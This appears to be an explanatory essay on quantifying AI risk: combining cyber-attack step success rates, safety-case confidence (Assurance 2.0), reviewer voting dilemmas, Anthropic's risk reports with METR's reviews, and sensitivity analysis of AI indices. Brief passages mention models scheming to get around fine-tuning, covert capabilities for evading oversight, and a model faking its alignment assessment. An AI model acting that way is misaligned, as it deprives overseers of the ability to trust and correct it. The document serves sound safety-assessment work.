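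The difference could be partly luck. The 95% interval for two successes in ten attempts runs from about 3% to 56%. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview reported three complete attacks instead of six, and the average of 22 steps may come from those earlier runs.

Multiplying the step scores would give a badly misleading estimate of the chance of finishing. Completing an average of 22 of 32 steps is a score of 69%, and 32 steps at 69% each give a chance of less than one in 100,000. This calculation wrongly treats steps that the model never reached as steps it failed. If each run ends at the first failure and every step is equally hard, an average of 22 implies a success rate of 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing, which is much closer to the observed results.

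Anterola and colleagues also multiplied a set of expert estimates for this kind of attacker and got 8.4%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 20% and 60% in the table, because they took the estimates from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, in which other steps are decisive. When they varied the estimates for the two steps that are bottlenecks in the simulated network, the product ranged from about 5% to about 12%. They based their main calculation of harm from such attackers on the complete attacks, not on this product.

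End-to-end tests have weaknesses too. When no run succeeds, they provide little information about how close the model came. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but a model with a true rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Larger token budgets also improve performance, with no sign of levelling off, so a completion rate applies only to the budget used in the test.

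A simulated network also covers only part of the threat. This one gives every model the same way in, so the result leaves out the chance of getting in, the number of attackers and the damage they would do. An analyst can use the measured completion rate in place of the 32 steps and multiply it by estimates for those other factors. If attackers got into a comparable network 10% of the time, a 60% completion rate would imply a 6% chance of overall success, provided the networks they got into were as hard to attack as the simulated one. If they mostly got into poorly defended networks, the chance of overall success would be higher.

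## Combining the claims of a safety case

A developer who has estimated the probability of an attack still has to argue that the model is safe enough to release. In a safety case, the argument starts with a *top claim*, for example that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides the top claim into *subclaims* and keeps dividing until each one is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as a test result or the record of a drill. Every step also needs a *side-claim*, which is the reason why the evidence or subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. Developers and reviewers add *defeaters*, recorded doubts about a claim, the quality of the evidence, or an inference.

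Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a small part of such an argument. They took the cyber-misuse template by Goemans and colleagues and filled in invented details. In their example, the developer claims to need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. This claim has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
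- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- Managers take the model offline within one day of learning that the top claim has become false.

The side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay.

### Sound evidence and a failed argument

The three deadlines add up to exactly seven days, so there is no slack. Suppose drills prove that everyone meets their deadline, but the updated safety case showing that the top claim is now false waits two days over a weekend before it reaches the managers. If each activity takes all the time it is allowed, the process lasts nine days. All three subclaims are true and their evidence is sound, but the conclusion is false. An auditor who checked only the drills would miss the error because it is in the side-claim.

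In another part of the example, the developer infers that an AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, because no new type of attack ever has. Even if the historical record is perfect, past attacks may be a poor guide to attacks that use AI. The record also leaves out losses from before detection.

Barrett and colleagues look for such gaps with Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in computer system safety. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treats the informal argument of a safety case as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. The developer has to state every premise, including the side-claims, so that the conclusion follows by simple logic. The evidence at the bottom of the argument is never certain, so assessors judge whether it is weighty enough and, if so, treat the claim it supports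 as true.

Weight here depends on how much a test raises the probability of a claim, as well as on how high that probability is. If a claim was 90% likely before a test and 92% likely afterwards, it is well supported, but the test contributed very little to that support.

An unresolved defeater works as a veto. In the example, one piece of evidence for the third subclaim is a successful test of the shutdown procedure. A reviewer objects that managers under pressure tend to keep a system running, so the test may not be representative. Until someone resolves this doubt, the subclaim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Assessors can accept minor doubts as residual risks, but they have to do so explicitly.

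Applying a cutoff to each component and then requiring all of them to pass discards the small doubts that remain after each pass. If assessors treat a claim as true once it is 95% likely, an argument with seven independent components can count as sound when the chance that they are all true is 70%. With 50 components, the chance is 8%. Philosophers call a similar problem the lottery paradox. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, but not that every ticket will.

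### Two ways to calculate confidence

To keep track of such doubts, Assurance 2.0 offers two calculations, which assessors are supposed to use only after they have judged the argument sound. Suppose a conclusion follows from k components, counting both subclaims and side-claims, and component i is true with probability pᵢ. The *product method* assumes that the components are independent and multiplies:

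$$P(\text{all true}) = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_k$$

The *sum of doubts* is the lower limit given earlier for a series of events. The argument fails if at least one component is false, and the probability of that is never higher than the sum of the separate doubts, 1 − pᵢ, so

$$P(\text{all true}) \ \ge\ 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i) \ =\ p_1 + \dots + p_k - (k-1)$$

Barrett and colleagues assumed confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three subclaims, given their evidence. They also assigned a confidence to the side-claim behind each piece of evidence and to the side-claim that joins the subclaims.

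| Claim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Update within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Whole process within seven days | – | 0.8 | 0.17 | −0.5, raised to 0 |

The product method gives a confidence of 0.17, and the sum of doubts gives 0. The zero means that the method can't guarantee any confidence, not that the argument is certainly wrong. This happens whenever the doubts add up to more than 1, and here the seven doubts add up to 1.5.

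The paper's derivation wrongly states that the sum of the doubts is exact when the failures are independent, and wrongly lists independence among the method's assumptions. The bound doesn't require independence, and it is exact when the failures are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no two can happen together. If two components each have a 30% chance of being false and the failures are mutually exclusive, the chance that at least one happens is 60%, the full sum. That chance is 1 − 0.7² = 51% if the failures are independent, and 30% if they always happen together.

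Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and staff may affect monitoring, updating and shutdown, and they count this against both methods. This shared dependence can make the product too high or too low, but adding the doubts still gives a valid lower limit on confidence. As with chains of attack steps, the upper limit is the probability of the least certain component. In this example, the confidence could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

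Barrett and colleagues also calculated how certain the components would have to be for an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven are equally certain, the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95 and the product requires p⁷ = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. The methods agree closely because overlaps between failures hardly matter when all the doubts are small. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95% for each, which few people could honestly claim for a prediction about how managers will behave in a crisis.

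### What a low figure means

The 17% is the probability that this argument holds, which can be much lower than the probability that its conclusion is true. If monitoring takes two days and the update takes three, the first subclaim is false, but the developer may still take the model offline within a week. The method leaves out this possibility because it treats the components as necessary as well as sufficient.

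The calculation also penalizes thoroughness. Any new claim with a confidence below 100% lowers the total, even if it only states an assumption the argument already made. If the developer deleted the four side-claims from the example, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.43, although nothing about the system would have changed. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise a result by hand to credit a more careful argument. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

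A developer could get a higher confidence figure by making a weaker claim, such as that the probability of serious harm is at most 1%, rather than that the model poses no risk. A decision-maker then needs two separate figures, the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it. Suppose the argument is 90% likely to be right, and the probability of harm is 1% if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

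The component probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by GPT-4o-mini, who gave estimates, saw a summary of the answers and estimated again. The panel then judged eight defeaters from the original template. For seven of them, it put the probability that the doubt would prove justified between 62% and 73%. For the eighth, the doubt that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, it gave 19%. With these figures, the chance that all eight doubts are unfounded is at most 27%, however the doubts are related, and about 0.03% if they are independent. The researchers expect further work on the case to resolve most of the doubts.

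Over ten runs, the panel's estimates had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but since every run uses the same model, all ten may share its mistakes.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, safety researchers at NASA, reviewed earlier proposals for such calculations in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Proponents had usually illustrated a technique with an example where it gave a plausible answer, and had rarely tested it in experiments or on historical cases. Graydon and Holloway found that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should recommend the techniques for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

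Suppose a system is safe only if its developer has controlled all of ten hazards, and an assessor averages the confidence in each. The assessor is 99% confident that the developer has controlled each of the first nine, but the developer has done nothing about the tenth. The average is 89%, although the claim that all ten are under control is certainly false. If the assessor divides each of the nine controlled hazards into ten smaller ones, with 99% confidence in each, the average rises to 98%. The same rule would have looked sensible in a case with ten similar hazards and good evidence for all of them.

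According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby expect that these criticisms don't apply to Assurance 2.0. Their main reason is that assessors check whether the argument is sound before they calculate any numbers. In the example, an assessor would notice that the claim about the tenth hazard has no support and would stop before calculating. Their other reason is that their methods are conservative. This is true of the sum of doubts but not always of the product, which is too high when failures tend to happen in different situations.

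The reply deals convincingly with missing support, but a sound structure doesn't make the component probabilities accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help most. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also cites them for the view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement.

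Comparing totals works well when the argument's structure stays the same. In the cyber example, refuting the doubt about monitoring would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown test would raise it to only 0.20. But if one version of an argument states its side-claims and another leaves them out, the less careful version gets the higher total.

Barrett and colleagues' method for choosing which doubt to investigate first can prioritize a doubt that has no effect on the total. They add the probability that the doubt is justified to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divide by the effort required. For the doubt about monitoring, the score is (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38. A doubt that was 90% likely to be justified and took the same effort would score 1.5 and come first, even if it had no effect on the total. The researchers note that the probabilities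 in their example are about ten times as large as the gains, and they advise testing other weights.

Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantified confidence. Of 19 people interviewed for a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed it negatively and one positively. For executives, Barrett and colleagues suggest showing the confidence figure next to separate ratings of the evidence, the reasoning and the degree of scientific agreement, which in the terms used for test scores is a profile rather than a single number.

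### Several arguments for one claim

So far, every component has been necessary. The calculation is different if a developer has several arguments that would each be enough to establish the claim. If the arguments are independent, the claim loses its support only when all of them fail, so two arguments that hold with probabilities of 80% and 70% support the claim with a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%. Barrett and colleagues leave this structure for future work, but we can repeat their calculation for it. The next table shows what is needed to reach 95% overall if every argument has seven equally certain components.

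| Separate arguments | Confidence needed in each argument | Confidence needed in each component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 93.6% |

A second argument increases the permissible doubt about each component fivefold, from 0.7% to 3.6%. This is a much more realistic target, but the increase depends on the arguments being separate. If they all assume that the model did its best in the tests, and that assumption is 90% certain, adding more arguments cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%.

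The same applies to several pieces of evidence for one claim. For a claim C with evidence E₁, the effect of further evidence E₂ is

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when, even given the first piece, it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a first test has raised confidence in a claim to 60%, and a model would pass a second test 90% of the time if the claim is true. If the second test is of a different kind, a model that wrongly passed the first might pass it only 20% of the time, and a pass would then raise confidence to 87%. If the second test is nearly a copy of the first, such a model might pass it 80% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence to only 63%.

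### Voting on the claims or on the conclusion

Several people usually review a safety case, and combining their opinions creates another problem, even if each reviewer reasons perfectly. Suppose the case for releasing a model depends on claim p, that the tests would have revealed any dangerous ability, and claim q, that they revealed none.

| Reviewer | Accepts p | Accepts q | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
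| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote on each claim, both claims pass by two votes to one and the case succeeds, but if they vote on the conclusion, the case fails by two votes to one. This problem, called the *discursive dilemma*, gets worse as the number of claims grows. With five claims and five reviewers who each reject a different one, every claim passes by four votes to one, although all five reviewers would reject the case.

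Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each reviewer, treat all reviewers alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. When the propositions include p, q and "p and q", no such rule always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements. The result resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, but concerns logically connected claims.

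The two procedures make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers judges any claim correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| State of the case | Approved by voting on claims | Approved by voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 80% | 70% |
| One claim false | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the conclusion blocks more bad safety cases than voting on each claim, but it also blocks more good ones. For a dangerous model, voting on the conclusion seems better. But an organization can easily end up voting on claims without having chosen to. For example, it might send the cyber claims to security experts and the shutdown claims to managers, then release the model once every group has approved its part, without anyone having judged the conclusion.

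Reviewers can use Assurance 2.0 to avoid the vote. A reviewer who rejects a claim can record the objection as a defeater, and the claim then stays unsupported until someone resolves the objection. This gives each reviewer a temporary veto, which slows the review but draws attention to the disputed premise.

The dilemma reverses when any one of several arguments would be enough to justify release. Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model lacks the ability to cause harm, that controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. If each of three reviewers accepts a different one of these, all three approve the release, even though each argument is rejected by two of them.

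### How Anthropic combines its claims

Anthropic's risk reports from 2026 are among the clearest public examples of such arguments, though their reasoning is mostly qualitative. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a separate claim that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend). This is a side-claim, because a good result in the assessment is reassuring only if the model couldn't have faked it.

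Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. The company breaks down the expected harm by type of misalignment, and for each type it considers how dangerous it is and whether anyone would stop the harm in time.

| Type of misalignment | Danger | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
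| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

In effect, the company multiplies within each row and then adds the rows. Either protection can keep a row's risk low by itself, but the total is low only if every row is. Two further claims cover dangers outside the table: that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to occur, and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

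Probabilities stated in words are hard to multiply because the same words can stand for different numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1% and a mitigation that is "somewhat likely" to succeed works 60% of the time, the remaining risk in the second row is 0.4%. If the terms mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about six times as much.

The "very unlikely" in that row also combines several arguments. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that this type of misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the probability starts at 20% and each independent argument cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. Four such arguments reduce the probability to 0.3%, but if all four depend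 on the same fact, they count as one and reduce it only to 7.7%.

The two protections share an assumption to some extent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them evade oversight unnoticed. If that claim is false, a lack of visible misalignment in earlier models and a good result in the assessment are both less reassuring, and the monitoring meant to limit the harm is less reliable. One error could therefore weaken both protections in every row. The report lists this possibility first among its limitations.

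A long report can also depend mostly on one piece of evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about capabilities, and so about risk, mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The structure of these reports also changes, which makes it harder to see which premise has changed when the conclusion does. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) from April, which covers Claude Mythos Preview, groups its evidence under headings such as training monitoring and relevant capabilities, while the August report is organized by claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low between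 February and August. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

### Agreement for different reasons

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than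 the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any of their conclusions.

Someone who recorded only the verdicts would count two ratings of "low" and might take the second as confirmation of the first. The second does lend some support to that conclusion, but little to the claim that Anthropic's safeguards work.

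The difference starts to matter with the next model. Suppose two reviewers agree that a model is safe if it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe or if its safeguards would prevent one, and they treat these two claims as independent.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Current model lacks the ability | 95% | 50% |
| Safeguards would work | 50% | 95% |
| Current model is safe | 97.5% | 97.5% |
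| Next model lacks the ability | 10% | 10% |
| Next model is safe | 55% | 95.5% |

The reviewers give the current model identical ratings. Their ratings of a more capable model differ by 40 points, although neither has changed their opinion of the safeguards. METR's position is closer to A's, so its agreement about the July models doesn't extend to stronger ones. As capabilities grow, its main reason for calling the risk low weakens, and the safeguards and alignment training have to compensate. A developer who wants to reuse an external review therefore needs to know which premises the reviewers accepted and at what level of capability each would stop being true.

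## Testing how far the verdict depends on the rule

People who rely on a combined score should know how much the rule could change before the verdict changed too. *Sensitivity analysis* means recomputing the verdict under other defensible choices of rule. The component scores stay fixed, so a spreadsheet is often enough.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the verdict, such as which model to buy.
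2. List the defensible alternatives for every choice in the rule: tests, scaling, weights, combining operation and cutoffs.
3. Change one choice at a time.
4. Change all of them together.
5. Report how often the decision changes, and which choices change it.

An assessor needs judgement mainly to choose which alternative rules to test. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the guide to the index-building software COINr, advises against trying every available method. For example, converting scores to ranks reduces the effect of outliers but hides exceptional performance, so it isn't a real alternative for an index meant to reward exceptional performance. The assessor should list the alternatives before seeing any results. Otherwise the assessor could choose near-copies of the original rule, which would make almost any verdict look solid. Even a good list is incomplete, so the analysis gives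 only a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### Changing several choices at once

In the invented table, A scored 90, 70 and 40, B scored 66, 66 and 65, and C scored 50, 94 and 52. Suppose a buyer would accept either raw percentages or a chance correction on test 3, and either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The buyer also doubts that all three tests belong in the comparison, so they combine the scores with all three tests and then with each test left out in turn (a *leave-one-out* test). This gives 16 rules with the following winners.

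| Tests used | Arithmetic, raw | Arithmetic, corrected | Geometric, raw | Geometric, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | A | B | B | B |
| Without test 1 | C | C | C | B |
| Without test 2 | B | B | B | B |
| Without test 3 | A | A | A | A |

The original rule is in the top left corner. Five single changes to it are possible, and A stays first after only one of them, removing test 3. B wins under eight of the 16 rules, A under five and C under three.

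Someone who changes only one thing at a time can miss a change in the winner. In the row without test 1, C wins with the chance correction alone and with the geometric mean alone, but B wins when the buyer uses both.

### Random weights and flip points

Weights can take any value, so nobody can list every possible set. The usual solution is to draw sets at random thousands of times and count how often each model wins. If every set is equally likely, A wins 39% of the time, C 34% and B 27%. No model wins half the time, so none is a robust winner.

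This is a harsh test, because three quarters of these weightings give one test more than half of the total weight. An assessor with some confidence in the published weights can vary each one within a range around its original value. In the COINr guide's version, the new weight is

$$w_i' = w_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim U[-\varphi w_i,\ \varphi w_i]$$

where U means that every value in the range is equally likely and φ sets the width of the range. The next table applies this to the three models, starting from equal weights and the plain average.

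| Change allowed in each weight | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 25% | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Up to 50% | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Any weighting | 39% | 27% | 34% |

Within the narrowest range of weights, nothing beats A. This result is correct but isn't very informative, because a 5% change moves a weight of 33.3% only to 31.7% or 35%, and few people could justify a weight that precisely.

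We can also search for the smallest change that reverses a ranking. If dᵢ is one model's lead over another on test i, which is negative where it trails, the order can flip once the allowed change reaches

$$\varphi^* = \frac{\left|\sum_i w_i d_i\right|}{\sum_i w_i |d_i|}$$

For A and C, the leads are 40, −24 and −12, so φ* is 4/76, or 5.3%. The 5% test does not quite reach this value. If one model is ahead on every test, the formula gives 100%, and no set of weights can put the other model first.

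This calculation works on any published scorecard that uses a weighted average. In SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI can disappear when the four dimension weights change by 13%, and Meta's lead over Google DeepMind can disappear when they change by 22%. This search finds the worst case, as Zhang and Hardt's did for benchmark suites, while testing random weights shows how often a lead disappears.

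*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) measures how far companies and industries are from the best use they could make of AI. Barr tested the index's weights over a narrow range, varying them by ±5% in 10,000 random draws. Nine industries moved by an average of 0.19 places, and he concluded that the data determine the rankings, not the weights. A 5% change, though, moves the largest weight from 25% only to 23.75% or 26.25%. The result rules out extreme fragility, but models A, B and C would have passed the same test.

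The percentages from any of these tests are shares of the rules tried, not probabilities that a model is the best, so they change with the list of rules. B wins least often when only the weights vary and most often under the 16 rules above. It would also be a mistake to settle the verdict by majority, because a model that three out of ten defensible rules classify as dangerous may still be dangerous even if the other seven classify it as safe.

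### Sobol indices

When several choices change together, an assessor also wants to know which ones matter most. *Sobol indices*, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the result among the choices. Let Y be the result and Xᵢ one of the choices, and let E stand for an average and V for a variance. The *first-order index* is

$$S_i = \frac{V\big[E(Y \mid X_i)\big]}{V(Y)}$$

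To calculate it, we fix choice i at each of its options, average the result over all the other choices, and see how much these averages differ. The *total index* is

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big[V(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{V(Y)}$$

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the choices except i. It measures how much variance would remain, on average, if everything except choice i were fixed. The total index therefore includes *interactions*, the effects that a choice has only in combination with others.

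For the 16 rules, let Y be 1 when A wins and 0 when it doesn't. The indices are as follows.

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to include | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Chance correction | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Type of mean | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The buyer should first decide which tests belong in the comparison. The chance correction and the type of mean have little effect on their own, but their total indices are too large to ignore. According to the OECD handbook, an assessor can fix a choice arbitrarily only if its total index is zero. With all three tests included, A wins only if the buyer uses both raw scores and the arithmetic mean.

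The OECD recalculated the Technology Achievement Index, a 2001 ranking of countries, for 23 countries while varying the scaling, the combining operation, the weighting method, the expert who supplied the weights and the indicator left out. For most countries, interactions between these choices accounted for more than half of the variance in rank. The Netherlands, for example, did well when a geometric mean was paired with weights from experts who had shared out a budget of points, but badly when a method based on pairwise comparisons of countries was paired with weights from pairwise comparisons of indicators. The combining operation had the largest influence overall, and countries in the middle of the table moved most.

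The standard interpretation of these indices assumes that the choices are independent. If they are, a choice's first-order index can't exceed its total index, and the first-order indices add up to at most 1. But some choices constrain others. For example, z-scores can be negative and an ordinary geometric mean can't use negative numbers, so an assessor who rules out using them together makes the two choices dependent. The indices are still usable, but a choice's first-order index may then partly reflect the effect of another choice that is often made with it.

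*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses three measurements to score 39 organizations on how efficiently they spend money on AI. One of these, which compares how often an organization reads stored text with how often it stores new text, has a first-order sensitivity index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. A first-order index larger than the total index should be impossible with independent inputs.

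The researchers sensibly advise readers to treat the indices as approximate. They blame the measurement's correlation of −0.30 with another one, but this explanation is doubtful because they also write that the method draws each measurement separately from its own distribution. If so, the simulated values are independent whatever the original correlation was, and a more likely cause is noise from too few simulations or from the random steps in the scoring method. The indices also describe which measurement drives the score, not how much the rule affects it.

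The findings of a sensitivity analysis also depend on which result it examines. Barr calculated first-order indices for the financial value that his framework assigns to closing a company's AI gap, relative to the cost. Two assumptions, the multiple of earnings at which a buyer would value the company and the share of the possible gains it would capture, accounted for 94% of the variance, while the gap score accounted for less than 1%. Someone who uses the framework to choose investments should therefore worry much more about those two assumptions than about the weights.

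### High correlations and changed decisions

Published analyses often summarize stability with Spearman's rank correlation between the original ranking and an alternative one. This correlation covers every item, but most decisions concern only a few. If the best of 100 models drops to tenth place and the nine behind it each move up by one, the correlation is still 0.9995.

*ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for language technology, such as text collections, AI models, benchmarks and dictionaries. Massoud and Ahmadi changed each of the six weights at random by up to 50% in 1,000 trials. Among the 4,559 languages with a score above zero, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.989. They also tried fixed alternatives.

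| Change | Overall correlation | Original top 20 still in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.959 | 17 |
| Benchmarks left out | 0.999 | 15 |
| AI models left out | 0.892 | 20 |

Leaving out benchmarks changes a quarter of the top 20 languages but barely affects the correlation, since only 210 languages appear in any of the benchmarks. Leaving out AI models lowers the correlation most but removes no languages from the top 20. In both cases, a funder choosing 20 languages would draw the wrong conclusion from the correlation.

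With equal weights, the correlation among the 518 languages that originally scored between 10 and 20 is only 0.220, so most of their order is lost. This is probably because equal weights double the importance of grammars and dictionaries, so languages with little else can overtake languages with a few digital resources. The overall correlation stays high because it mainly reflects the large differences between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Massoud and Ahmadi advise readers to treat the individual ranks of languages scoring below 50 as indicative.

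Rank correlations also miss a change that moves every score in the same direction, even when many scores cross a cutoff. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. It takes a weighted average of six category scores and sorts the results into five tiers, with cutoffs at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995 with the original ranking and moved one jurisdiction to another tier. An extreme scheme, with 30% each for research and adaptive capacity and 10% for each of the other four, still gave a correlation of 0.957 but moved ten jurisdictions to another tier.

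Those two categories have the highest average scores, so the extreme scheme raises the average total by about seven points, from 33 to 40. When we recalculate the totals from the published category scores, nine jurisdictions rise from "Minimally Prepared" to "Partially Prepared" and none falls. Rounding probably explains the missing tenth jurisdiction. A government that acts on its tier would notice the change even if its rank stayed the same. The example shows why an index with tiers needs a count of tier changes, although few people would defend the extreme weights and the result from equal weights is more relevant to most readers.

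The United Kingdom and the European Union kept the first two places under every weighting that Rost tried. Part of this result is automatic, because the UK scores at least as high as the EU in all six categories, so no weights could have put the EU ahead.

### Alternatives that the published range leaves out

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compares 135 countries and includes one of the most thorough tests of an AI-related index. Policy counts for 60% of the score, enabling conditions for 30% and civil society involvement for 10%. A statistical audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, using seven scaling methods, three sets of weights, two kinds of mean and several rank-based rules. Some of the rank-based rules ignore the structure of the index and combine the indicators directly.

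The top and bottom of the ranking were stable, but about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places even among the rules that keep the original structure and a linear scale. Equal weights had a large effect on a few countries because they raise the weight of civil society from 10% to 33%. The geometric mean changed the rankings most, especially when combined with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores.

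The auditors softened the geometric mean's penalty for low scores by adding 50 to each of the three main scores before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. For two equally weighted scores of 0 and 100, this gives 36.6, compared with 50 for the arithmetic mean and 0 for an ordinary geometric mean.

In contrast, leaving out single indicators changed the ranking very little. Removing the most influential one, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined 34 places, an average of a quarter of a place per country. An index builder who ran only this test would have missed the choices that affect the ranking most.

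The rank intervals in the report cover only the 15 rules that use linear scaling and an arithmetic mean, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Some are still wide. China ranks 42nd with an interval of 40 to 72, and South Africa ranks 77th with an interval of 48 to 79. Adeleke and colleagues argue that these rules match the design of the index. Their argument is reasonable if readers accept that strong policy can offset a lack of civil society involvement. Readers who don't accept this need wider intervals, because the published ones leave out the alternative with the largest effect.

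The broad choice of weighting method affects the Token Efficiency Index far more than small adjustments within one method do. Wong and colleagues report that scores stayed within narrow bands when they varied the scaling limits and the way scores were combined. But the rank correlation between equal weights and a method that gives each organization its most favourable weights was only 0.14. One organization ranked 34th under the first method and 2nd under the second. The researchers prefer a third method, which compares each organization with random groups of its peers, and its correlation with equal weights is 0.54.

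### Sampling error

A ranking can also change because of which questions the assessor happened to ask. Asking more questions reduces this *sampling error* in the component scores, but it doesn't remove the ranking's dependence on the rule for combining them.

Suppose each test in the invented table has 100 questions, and luck affects each answer independently. The standard error of A's lead over B, which measures how much the lead would typically vary with new questions, is about 3.7 points. The lead is one point, so it could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions per test, the standard error falls to 0.37 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. But if the scores stay the same, A still wins under only 39% of all weightings.

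Error bars therefore can't replace a sensitivity analysis. On small benchmarks, they may also understate sampling error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual method makes error bars much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

Repeating the scoring can change a result even more than changing the rule does. Rost used language models to score the jurisdictions, and experts reviewed the results. In repeated runs, the total for the Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 put it 19th, but 50.3 would have put it first if the others had kept their published scores. No reasonable change of weights would have had such a large effect.

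Sampling error is harder to separate from dependence on the rule when a benchmark has many subjects. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. It tested each pair of models to see whether one was reliably better. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models reliably better than it, and its worst possible rank is 15 minus the number reliably worse.

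The researchers varied the unit they treated as a random draw, which did not change the average difference between any two models. When they treated all 570,000 combinations of question and prompt as separate observations, every model had a definite rank. Treating the prompts as the sample gave a similar result. But when they treated the subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth.

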